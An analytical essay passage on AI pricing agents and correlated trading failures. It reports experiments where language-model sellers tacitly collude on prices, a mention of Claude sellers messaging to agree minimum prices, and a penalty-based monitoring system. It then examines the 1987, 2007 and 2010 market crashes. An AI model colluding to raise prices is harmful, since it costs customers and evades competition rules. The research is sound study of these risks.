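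Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee says the same order appeared in the four-model market, but Claude sellers earned slightly more than DeepSeek sellers there. The general pattern fits the theory of price leadership, in which one firm keeps its price high and its followers win customers from it by charging a little less. The pattern also fits the two GPT-4 sellers with different instructions, so it does not require models from different developers. An authority that punished only the seller that raised the price could miss the sellers that profited most.

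### Predicting a mixed market from copies

Most developers can easily test copies of their own model together, so it matters how well such a test would have predicted their model's behavior among other developers' models. In the table below, each row gives the average index of one model's sellers, and each column shows which model the other two sellers ran on, except the last, which shows the market with one seller per model. Bold figures come from markets of four copies of the same model.

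| Model | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | **0.72** | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Claude | 0.95 | **0.79** | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | **0.24** | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | **−0.15** | −0.29 |

The test would have misled DeepSeek most. Copies of its model ended fairly close to the competitive outcome, but the same model captured most of the monopoly gain when it had two Gemini sellers to follow. The test would have misled Anthropic in the opposite direction, because copies of its model colluded strongly but the model earned much less against DeepSeek or GPT.

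Someone who knew all four same-model results would have predicted the seven mixed markets better, but not very well. The expected index was off by 0.22 on average, roughly twice the error that random variation between runs would produce. Expected prices were reasonably accurate for the three mixtures without GPT, with a largest error of 0.15. For the mixtures with GPT, the errors ranged from 0.40 to 0.72, as large as the whole distance between the competitive and the monopoly price.

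Some of the models' habits carried over to markets with sellers from several developers. Gemini and Claude sellers opened at the same price in every market, and GPT sellers adjusted their prices as much among rivals as among their own copies. A developer could therefore learn more by testing its model against a mix of scripted sellers, such as one that holds a high price, one that undercuts by a few cents and one that keeps changing its price.

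Testing markets that mix models was not difficult. Lee, a lone academic, used the models' public interfaces and collected all 220 runs in two sessions of about three hours each. But four sellers can use four models in 35 combinations, and the experiment covered 11 of them. It left out every market with three sellers on one model and one on another, which is what results when all four use the same model and one switches. The sellers also all had the same prompt, whereas real competitors write their own.

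### Patience, data and model size

Keppo and colleagues concluded that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, which sounds like the opposite of Lee's conclusion. However, in their main experiments, two copies of one DeepSeek model competed, and the copies differed in what the operator told them or let them see. The study did not pair language models from rival developers.

They chose these differences with the help of a simple theory. Two sellers keep a high price until one of them notices that the other has undercut it, after which both charge the competitive price forever. Let C be a seller's profit per period at the high price, N its profit under competition, and D its profit in a period when it undercuts. If the rival notices undercutting with probability ρ, a seller has no reason to undercut as long as the weight δ that it puts on the next period's profit satisfies

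δ ≥ (D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)]

In the two-seller market, each seller's profit per period is 0.337 when both charge the monopoly price (C) and 0.223 when both charge the competitive price (N). A seller that drops to the competitive price while its rival keeps the monopoly price earns about 0.368 (D). If the rival always notices the cut, keeping the monopoly price is the better choice as long as δ, the weight a seller gives next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least about 0.21. If the rival notices one time in ten, δ has to be at least 0.73. A seller that cares only about the present has a δ of 0 and will always undercut.

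The experimental results matched the direction of these predictions. In one experiment, Keppo and colleagues told one seller to use a δ of 0.95 and the other a δ of 0. In another, both sellers were patient, but one could not see its rival's past prices. They later repeated these tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. As in Calvano's market, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93.

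| Two sellers | Average price, DeepSeek model | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Prices fell in every case, but "weaker collusion" is a doubtful description of the result for GPT-5-mini. Its patient copies had charged more than the monopoly price, and both differences brought the average price closer to it. If both sellers charged 2.00, each would earn about 0.33 per period, compared with 0.24 at 2.31, so the lower price would benefit the sellers as well as their customers.

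A difference in model size had almost no effect on price. When a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters competed with one of 14 billion, the average price was 1.78, though the sellers took more than twice as long to reach similar prices. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that established the high price early and the smaller one as its follower. The larger model later charged slightly less than the smaller one, so unlike Gemini it did not leave the advantage to its rival. Both models came from the same developer and had learned from the same larger DeepSeek model, so the test provides little evidence about competing developers.

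Most of the disagreement with Lee arises because the two studies varied different things. Keppo and colleagues mostly varied things that an operator decides, while Lee kept those fixed and varied the model. Sellers can differ in patience and data even if they rent the same model, and they can have the same instructions and market reports even if their models differ. A market where every seller uses one developer's model might therefore be less prone to collusion than a mixed one.

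The number of sellers matters too, but probably less than Keppo and colleagues suggest. They report that five patient copies charged only 3% more than the competitive price, but they use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. Their demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31 for five sellers, so the copies' average price of 1.51 was about 15% above it.

### Dividing the market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of collusion in *Institutional AI*. In their experiment, two firms decide how much of two products to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival can. The firms may then collude by dividing the market, with each supplying most of one product.

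Three of the pairs each used two copies of one model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three combined two of these models. Each run was scored from 0 to 4 on how far the firms specialised and how unequally they shared each product's sales, compared with ordinary competition. Across 90 runs without any rules against collusion, the average score was 3.1, and half the runs reached the top level, "severe". In Lee's account of the study, pairs from different developers scored about as high as pairs of copies.

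But a high score does not necessarily mean high prices. The experiment builds on an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which unit costs were 40 and 50 and the price was 100 minus half the total output. Under ordinary competition, the cheaper producer would make about 47 units of a product and its rival 27, at a price of about 63. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the firms often ended up making roughly 80 and 5 units. That division would count as severe, yet the price would be only 57.50 and each firm's profit would be about the same as under competition.

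The similar scores of mixed and same-model pairs do not contradict the large price differences that Lee found. A firm has good reason to concentrate on what it makes cheaply, whichever model runs it and whatever its rival does, so models from different developers could end up dividing the market even if they predict one another poorly.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mainly studied how to prevent such outcomes. Banning collusion in the firms' prompts made no reliable difference. A monitoring system that used public market data and could warn, fine or suspend a firm cut the share of severe runs from 50% to 5.6%. The penalties are meant to cancel the expected gain from collusion, so if colluding brings a firm an extra profit of 10 per round and the system catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost the firm at least 40. The system needed no access to the models, so a marketplace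 could in principle use it on models from different developers. However, it penalised the same signs of division that the score measures, so the improvement doesn't establish that customers paid less.

A ban in the prompt worked much better for Keppo and colleagues. When they told patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the average price dropped from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. This may be because a seller can obey simply by lowering its price, whereas a firm that specialises in its cheaper product may not classify that as collusion. Either way, the operator has to add the ban and may profit from leaving it out.

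### Cheap models in a simple market

Lee used the cheapest models with minimal reasoning, so the results may not hold for each developer's other models. OpenAI's models differ too much for "GPT" to count as one type of seller. Copies of GPT-4 came close to monopoly profits, while copies of the small OpenAI model that Lee used drifted far above the monopoly price. More reasoning evidently does not guarantee competitive prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their two-seller experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, and it charged about 1.79 on average, well above the competitive price of 1.47.

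The markets are also simple. In Lee's markets, all sellers had the same costs and equally good products, demand never changed, and no new competitor could enter. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high despite random changes in demand and a difference in quality, but they tested this only with copies of GPT-4. No comparable check exists for the mixed markets.

The sellers in these pricing experiments also could not talk to one another, unlike Anthropic's Claude sellers, which messaged each other and agreed on minimum prices. Messages might matter even more between models from different developers, because the models would no longer have to infer each other's intentions from prices. For example, if GPT sellers could agree on a price, their prices might stop drifting, and a market that never settled without messages might settle at the monopoly price.

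Lee expects the ranking of the four models to go out of date soon, since developers replace their models every few months. This is a particular problem for tests of mixed groups, because a test of four developers' models needs repeating whenever any of the four releases an update. A developer testing copies of its own model has to repeat the test only when it changes that model.

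## Similar trading strategies in October 1987 and August 2007

Rival firms can cause harm together without sharing a model or vendor, and even without watching one another's prices as the simulated sellers did. In October 1987 and August 2007, competing investment firms sold similar holdings at about the same time without having agreed to, and each firm's sales lowered the value of the others' holdings.

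### A rule that sells as prices fall

In the 1980s, many large American investors, including pension funds, used portfolio insurance, which was a trading strategy rather than a policy from an insurer that would cover their losses. A vendor's computer model calculated how a fund should divide its money between shares and cash at each level of the market, with less in shares as prices fell and more as they rose.

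A simplified rule shows how much selling this can require. Suppose a fund's managers never want it to be worth less than $100 million, and always hold shares worth three times the amount by which its value exceeds that floor. When the fund is worth $150 million, they hold 3 × $50 million, or $150 million, in shares, which is the whole fund. If the market falls by 10%, the fund is worth $135 million and should hold 3 × $35 million, or $105 million, in shares. The managers therefore sell $30 million of shares, a fifth of the original portfolio.

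The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), often called the Brady Commission, found that a typical portfolio insurance model required sales of more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. One fund can sell that much without moving the market, but by October 1987 portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year.

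Most vendors sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was faster and cheaper than selling the shares themselves. When futures became cheap compared with shares, other traders bought futures and sold shares to profit from the difference. This passed the selling pressure from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York.

Share prices began to slide on Wednesday 14 October, after poor trade figures and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close, the market was down about 10%. Under their models, the insurers should therefore have sold at least $12 billion (20% of $60 billion), but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one vendor advised a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

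On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day fall since at least the early 1920s. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of the $21 billion in shares traded in New York. In the futures market, portfolio insurers sold the equivalent of $4 billion, more than 40% of the volume excluding trades by market makers (dealers who continuously offer to buy and sell). Portfolio insurers' sales in the two markets made up about 15% of the $41 billion traded, including trades by market makers. To follow their models fully, the insurers would have had to sell several times as much.

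### How much portfolio insurance explains

The 15% share may understate the insurers' influence. Other traders understood the models, could see that the insurers had fallen behind in their selling, and had reason to sell first and buy back later at a lower price. The insurance had also encouraged pension funds to put more money into shares while prices were rising, because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

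However, most of the selling came from other investors. A few mutual funds, whose customers were withdrawing money, sold about $900 million of shares on the Monday. London's market was down 10% by midday, before New York opened, but this is weaker evidence of an independent cause than it seems. London had been closed on Friday because of a storm and was catching up with New York's fall, and some American fund managers were selling there to get ahead of the rush at home.

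The Brady Commission concluded that the bad news set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds, which other traders then made worse. Not everyone accepted this. In *October 19*, a September 1988 bibliography of studies of the crash, Grundfest (1988) called the studies' analyses conflicting. He was then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market.

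People disagreed about whether futures had dragged shares down. On Monday morning, futures seemed far cheaper than the shares they were based on. The *Final Report* (1988) of an inquiry for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most of these futures traded, attributes much of this gap to late openings. Many shares had not yet started trading, so the index still included their Friday prices. The exchange had an interest in defending futures, but the Brady Commission describes the opening the same way.

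Portfolio insurance probably deepened a fall that had begun for other reasons. The size of its effect is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what everyone else would have done if the insurers had not been selling.

### The losses of August 2007

The trouble in August 2007 involved hedge funds that used computers to pick shares. A fund that is "long" a share owns it and gains if the price rises. A fund that is "short" a share has borrowed it and sold it, and gains if the price falls. A market-neutral fund holds equal amounts in long and short positions, so a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect on it.

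In the week of 6 August 2007, several of these funds had the worst losses in their history, although the overall stock market barely moved during the first days of the losses. According to press reports, some of the most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% that month. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Moves of that reported size mainly suggest that the models used to calculate the standard deviations were wrong.

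The funds kept their positions secret. To investigate, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, rebuilt a simple market-neutral strategy and calculated what it would have earned from the prices of American shares. Each day, it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, in the expectation that some of the difference will reverse. With N shares, the amount invested in share i on day t is

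ω(i, t) = −(1/N) × [R(i, t − 1) − R(m, t − 1)]

R(i, t − 1) is the share's return on the previous day, and R(m, t − 1) is the average return of all the shares. If three shares returned +3%, 0% and −3%, the strategy shorts the one that rose, takes no position in the one that didn't move, and buys an equal amount of the one that fell. The long and short positions always add up to zero, which makes the strategy market-neutral.

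The strategy had become less profitable over the years. Its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, before trading costs. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund in 2006 would have needed positions worth about eight times its capital, with long and short positions counted together. Khandani and Lo used this ratio to estimate what real funds might have lost:

| Day in August 2007 | Positions worth twice the capital | Positions worth eight times the capital |
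|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With the higher ratio, the strategy lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that kept its positions at their original size through Friday would have ended the four days down only about 4%, but one that closed them on Thursday evening would have missed the recovery.

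### What Khandani and Lo inferred

The table shows what a hypothetical fund would have earned, and Khandani and Lo inferred the cause. They think someone sold one or more large market-neutral portfolios in a hurry on 7 and 8 August. The American and foreign share indexes they checked rose on both days, so ordinary share funds were probably not selling heavily. Friday's rebound suggests that the sellers needed cash, since sales based on bad news about the companies should have lowered prices for longer.

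Khandani and Lo's account of the seller's motive is more speculative. They suspect that a fund or a bank's trading desk had lost money on mortgage-related investments in July and sold shares because shares were easy to sell. Other funds with similar holdings then lost money and reduced their own positions, which led to further losses on Wednesday and Thursday. Khandani and Lo had no inside information and warn that they "may be far off the mark".

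In a follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to revise the timing of events. They found signs of trouble from July onward and identified two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and another on the morning of Monday 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally stood ready to trade withdrew their money. These findings support the idea of hasty selling, but a single sale on Tuesday is too simple an explanation. Some losses later in the week may have come from a lack of buyers.

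The funds could have lost money together without using similar software. In a thought experiment from the 2007 paper, several funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one fund quickly closes its positions, they all lose money, however good or bad the strategy is.

The funds' positions were likely to overlap because their analysts studied the same historical prices and found the same patterns, such as cheap shares doing better than expensive ones. Many firms also used standard risk models from a few vendors. Overlapping data can lead AI models from different developers to make similar errors, and it probably had a comparable effect on these funds.

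### The arithmetic of forced selling

Borrowing can force a fund to sell many of its shares after a small loss. Suppose a fund with $100 million of its own money borrows $700 million and buys $800 million of shares, eight times its capital. The shares then fall by 3%, and its lenders require it to return to the original ratio.

| | Before | After the 3% fall | After selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $800 million | $776 million | $608 million |
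| Fund's capital | $100 million | $76 million | $76 million |
| Ratio | 8 | 10.2 | 8 |

The fund loses $24 million, or 24% of its capital. It can then hold only 8 × $76 million = $608 million of shares, so it has to sell $168 million, about 22% of what remains. In general, a fund that holds L times its capital and loses a share x of its positions must sell this fraction of the rest:

x(L − 1) / (1 − x)

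A fund that borrows nothing has L = 1 and never has to sell for this reason. A market-neutral fund with $400 million long and $400 million short would have to cut slightly more. If its long positions fall by 3% and its short positions rise by 3%, it also loses $24 million, but its positions still total $800 million, so it must reduce them by 24%. This loss is realistic, since Khandani and Lo's strategy lost about 3.4% of the value of its positions over the three bad days.

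If ten funds each hold $800 million of the same shares, they have to sell $1.68 billion between them. If those sales push prices down another 1%, each fund loses a further 8% of its capital and must sell about 7% of its remaining shares. The selling stops when prices fall far enough to attract buyers who are not forced to sell themselves.

Similar positions expose funds to the same losses, and falling prices spread losses from one fund to another. Each fund acts prudently by reducing its risk, and the spiral of falling prices and losses appears only when many funds do so together.

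### What a firm could have known

A fund in 2007 could test its own software thoroughly and still miss the danger of so many similar funds selling at once. It didn't know its rivals' positions, and historical prices contained little sign of what would happen. For example, the strategy that Khandani and Lo rebuilt had shown no unusual losses in August 1998, when a Russian default ruined several funds that traded bonds.

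Any fund could have seen some warning signs, though, by repeating Khandani and Lo's calculation with public share prices. The strategy's returns had been shrinking for years. This would have suggested that investors were putting more money into the same opportunities, but not how much of it they would have to withdraw quickly. Even a fund that saw the danger had a reason to keep borrowing, because it would earn less than its rivals if it cut back alone.

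Vendors of portfolio insurance were better placed in 1987 to estimate the sales their strategy would cause. Three insurers made $2.8 billion of the $4 billion in futures sales on 19 October. A large vendor knew its own rule and how much money followed it, as a developer with many copies of one model would. It could have estimated how much its clients would have to sell after a 10% fall and compared that with normal trading volumes, but it would still have had to guess at its competitors' sales. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former member of the commission's staff blames one vendor, LOR, and its imitators for selling portfolio insurance to too many investors.

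### Whether AI traders copy one another

Traders herd when they set aside their own information and follow what others do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their private information and herded less than humans do. Hansen and Lee conclude that investment advice from AI could lead to fewer price bubbles. However, they could get the models to herd in situations where following others was the best choice by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit.

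This result is reassuring about behavior spreading from one agent to another, but it provides little evidence about common causes. The funds of 2007 lost money together because they had separately reached similar positions. If a thousand copies of one model read the same news report, their "private" information is identical, and they may all sell without observing one another. In a conference discussion of the study, Liu notes that AI could in theory either increase or reduce herding, and that its effect on financial stability is also ambiguous.

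Simulated investors may also all withdraw their money at once, and whether they do can depend as much on the type of AI as on the state of the economy. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. Q-learning investors, which learn by trial and error like Calvano's sellers, all withdrew even when economic conditions were good. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after one bad experience and so never discovers that it is usually safe. Language models never withdrew in good conditions, but their decisions were hard to predict when conditions were middling.

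### Same-model and mixed trading groups

Economists have long studied bubbles by having people trade an asset whose true value they know. Human traders often push the price far above that value before it crashes. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment with language models, using some markets made up of copies of one model and others that mixed several models. Prices generally stayed near the true value, and the models' strategies varied less than people's. Similar strategies are harmless while they are sound, but if they fail, fewer traders are left to take the other side.

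In *Machine Spirits* (2026), markets of six copies of the same model behaved consistently from run to run. Markets of Qwen3-14B or OLMO-Think formed bubbles every time, while markets of some other models kept to the asset's fundamental price throughout. When six different models traded together, outcomes varied widely between runs with the same line-up, and only some runs had bubbles.

Diversity did not make the traders' errors independent, either. For N traders whose forecasts miss the price by e₁, e₂ and so on, with an average miss of ē, the mean squared error has two parts:

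(1/N) Σ eᵢ² = ē² + (1/N) Σ (eᵢ − ē)²

The term ē² is the error the traders share, and the rest comes from disagreement between them. In the mixed markets, the shared part was 41% of the total. If six traders' errors were independent, equally large and zero on average, the shared part would be about one sixth, or 17%. By the variance formula given earlier, 41% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.29. Some of this correlation may arise because all the traders respond to the same price history, so it does not measure how similar the models themselves are.

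These results support the claim that a developer can usefully test its own copies, since a few runs would have shown that Qwen3-14B forms bubbles. Testing mixed markets is also possible, but the result of one run does little to predict the next. To find out which model pushes a market into a bubble, an experimenter could use simpler mixtures, such as those in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), where 12 agents ran on one model and 12 on another.

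### Central banks' warnings about common models

In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that reliance on AI in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour that disrupts markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he was concerned about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data. It also reports that Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, pointed to the concentration of technology providers.

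The Federal Reserve's survey supports this worry less than its headline figure suggests. The share of the Fed's market contacts who named AI as a risk to financial stability rose from 30% in November 2025, as WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025) reported, to 87% a year later. But in 2025 they mainly feared that share prices depended on enthusiasm for AI, and in 2026 their main concerns were cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and disappointing earnings.

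The International Monetary Fund has similarly warned about firms that rely on the same models, data and cloud services. It advises regulators to monitor shared AI exposures and encourages regular stress tests of AI systems, according to Business Today's *AI could become the next financial shock*.

In 2007, different software had led firms to similar positions, so a list of which firms used which models would not have revealed the danger. Regulators would also need to add up firms' positions and borrowing, which would reveal crowding whatever software had caused it. Position data could still miss firms that hold different shares but would react to the same news by selling the same ones. To find such firms, a regulator could run several firms' trading systems through the same scenario and add up their orders, much as Calvano and colleagues suggest for pricing algorithms.

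## Different trading programs in the crash of 6 May 2010

The investors who sold together in 1987 and 2007 followed similar strategies, but in the crash of 6 May 2010, often called the Flash Crash, programs with different owners, rules and purposes traded with one another. American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, and no news explained either movement. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. The fall briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

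The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares. They traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was then worth about $55,000. The E-mini trades only on an electronic exchange in Chicago owned by CME Group.

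### From 2:32 to 3:08

Prices had been weak all day because of the Greek debt crisis, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. The press identified the company as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

The company used a program to sell contracts at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and programs that also accounted for price and time.

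| New York time | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. Fast traders and other buyers absorb the first contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts that they had built up. The price falls by about 3% in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up holding only about 200 more. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
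| 2:45:28 | The price reaches its low of 1,056. Waiting buy orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software halts trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then rises. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the drop. |

As in 1987, arbitrageurs spread the fall in futures prices to the New York stock market by buying futures and selling shares. The five-second halt applied only to futures, and some shares kept falling after it because hardly anyone was offering to buy them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as clearly mistaken, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

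### How selling can raise its own speed limit

Tying sales to volume is normally cautious, because high volume usually means there are many buyers, and a seller whose sales make up only 9% of it should not move the price much. But volume also includes sales between traders who each want to resell the contract within seconds.

A simple model shows how the two can feed each other. Suppose unrelated trading amounts to N contracts a minute. The program sells a share k of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells then changes hands m more times among fast traders. Total volume in minute t is

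V(t) = N + (1 + m) × k × V(t − 1)

As long as (1 + m)k is below 1, volume settles at N / [1 − (1 + m)k]. With N = 20,000 and k = 9%, the results are:

| Resales of each contract | Volume per minute | Program's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,000 | 2,000 | 38 minutes |
| Five | 43,500 | 3,900 | 19 minutes |

The resales double the program's selling speed, although no additional buyers want to keep the contracts. With more than about ten resales, volume would grow until the program had nothing left to sell. I chose N and m for illustration, but the CFTC and SEC staff described the same mechanism, which emerged from the interaction between the sell program and the fast traders.

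How much the loop contributed is less certain. CME Group (2010) pointed out that in the three and a half minutes before the low, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales, below its 9% target. The delay in the program's rule could explain this, because if volume doubles every minute, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's.

The program's sales after the halt make it harder to blame the market's fall on its selling speed alone. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen and a half minutes before the halt and the remaining 40,000 in the six or seven minutes afterwards, so it was selling more than twice as fast while the price was rising. By then, buyers had returned. The loop was dangerous because it kept the program selling when buyers had withdrawn.

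### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (*The Flash Crash*, 2017) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the three days before the crash without ever holding a large position. They classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, almost 200 accounts, as market makers. Neither group had a duty to keep trading.

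On the day of the crash, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. But during the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. The high-frequency traders could hold a contract only briefly before someone else had to buy it. Much of the excess went to traders who were probably selling shares at the same time.

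Kirilenko and colleagues also measured second by second how the traders' holdings changed with the price. During the fall, this relationship was much the same as on the three previous days for the high-frequency traders, but it changed for the market makers.

The high-frequency traders' usual behaviour could still be harmful. On the previous days, they had made about 34% of the sales that immediately used up a waiting buy order, but their share rose to 55% just before the price dropped by a step. They often took the last buy orders at the old price. On an ordinary day, this costs slower traders a little money. On 6 May, it used up buy orders that nobody was replacing. A firm that had tested its fast trader on ordinary days could have predicted fairly well how the program would behave in the crash, but not what the market would do.

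In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Their claims about cause are more cautious in the published version, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group defended the seller, arguing that the order was a legitimate hedge, that it made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts, and that the program sold more than half of it while the market was rising. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed said that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

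The 1.3% figure is a poor measure of the order's burden on the market. Most of those 5.7 million contracts passed between traders who soon sold them again, whereas the fund company needed buyers who would keep them. Its order was more than twelve times the largest combined position of the high-frequency traders and market makers. According to the CFTC and SEC staff, the order produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year. But the order can't fully explain the crash, because the company had sold as much before without one.

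In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, and alleged that his large sell orders had contributed to the crash. A spoofer places orders and cancels them before anyone can accept, so that other traders see more supply or demand than there is. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish how his orders affected the market on 6 May. By the authorities' own account, he cancelled the main batch at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he used similar methods on many days when the market did not crash. His orders may have weakened an already weak market, but they are much less likely to have been the main cause of the crash.

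In response to the charges, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the 2010 findings, whose account of the crash begins with a sale of futures.

Another study called *The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) looked at the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices in line across exchanges, so a seller on one exchange can draw on buyers on the others. If they stop, the seller has only the local buyers. An INSEAD Knowledge article on the study reports that prices had diverged across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash.

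Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. Arbitrage becomes riskier when prices jump around, so its breakdown could be a result of the turmoil as well as a cause. Their account and the official one could both be right if arbitrageurs first spread the selling from Chicago to New York and then withdrew.

The sequence of events in the futures market is well documented, but how much each part contributed to the crash is unsettled, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the large order or without Sarao. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

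### Programs that differed and programs that were alike

The crash is a standard example of harm from a mixture of different programs. The sell program and the fast traders followed very different rules, but the fast traders resembled one another. They all kept small holdings for short periods, so when one wanted to sell, the others soon did too. If one fast trader had been willing to hold 20,000 contracts until the next morning, the group might have stopped passing contracts back and forth.

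So the extra volume came from traders with similar rules, and it did harm because the sell program, which followed a different rule, treated it as demand. A firm that ran several copies of its own fast trader together might have seen them trade contracts back and forth, but it would not have seen the sell program speed up in response.

The evidence for this similarity is weak because Kirilenko and colleagues chose the 16 accounts for their shared trading pattern. They then reported on the accounts as a group to protect confidentiality, so the totals may hide differences between them. Some accounts also had features in common that the study doesn't describe, so there may have been fewer than 16 independent traders.

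In the stock market, similar precautions made the crash worse. Many firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price movement so that staff could check for faulty data or unexpected losses. This is sensible for one firm, but on 6 May, according to CFTC and SEC staff, many systems paused at about the same time, which removed buyers when they were most needed. Although the firms had written their own software, they had the same reason to include such a rule, and the same price movement triggered it.

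### Who could see the problem and who could stop it

E-mini traders could see the prices and sizes of waiting orders near the current price, and every completed trade, but not the identities of the traders involved. The fund company could not tell whether rising volume meant new buyers or the same contracts passing back and forth between traders. The fund company and each fast trader could have stopped their own programs, but not one another's.

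The exchange received every E-mini order and knew which account it came from. Without needing to analyse the loop, its software checked whether the next set of automatic orders would push the price more than six index points, about 0.6%, in one go. If so, it halted trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, and trading then restarted with an auction.

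Trading halted for five seconds, a long time for a computer, and buyers returned. The timing makes it plausible that the halt stopped the fall in price, particularly because the sell program kept running afterwards. But this is a single case, and the low price might have attracted buyers anyway.

The exchange's view was also limited, because it did not cover the stock exchanges, where the trouble continued. Having the records did not guarantee quick understanding either. Five days after the crash, CME Group said its review had found no evidence of improper trading, but the authorities later accused Sarao of spoofing on the afternoon of the crash. The regulators could combine records from several markets, yet they took almost five months to publish their full findings.

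### Circuit breakers and compulsory tests

Most of the American rules that followed extended the use of trading halts, or circuit breakers. Under a pilot scheme in 2010, exchanges stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that had moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013, the scheme began to be replaced by a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually more than 5% away for large companies. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses.

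Regulators also tightened the market-wide circuit breakers introduced after the 1987 crash. The lowest threshold had been a 10% fall in the Dow, which the market did not reach on 6 May. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has been enough to halt trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. The halt applies across exchanges. If only one market halted, sellers could move to another. CME Group's chief executive had called for a coordinated review of this kind after the 2010 crash.

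CME Group still uses very short pauses. When share futures fell sharply at the start of an evening session in December 2018, it imposed several ten-second pauses, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). During the pauses, the exchange accepted orders with a price limit and rejected those without one. It said the pauses had prevented a harder fall, which is plausible but cannot be checked from that evening alone.

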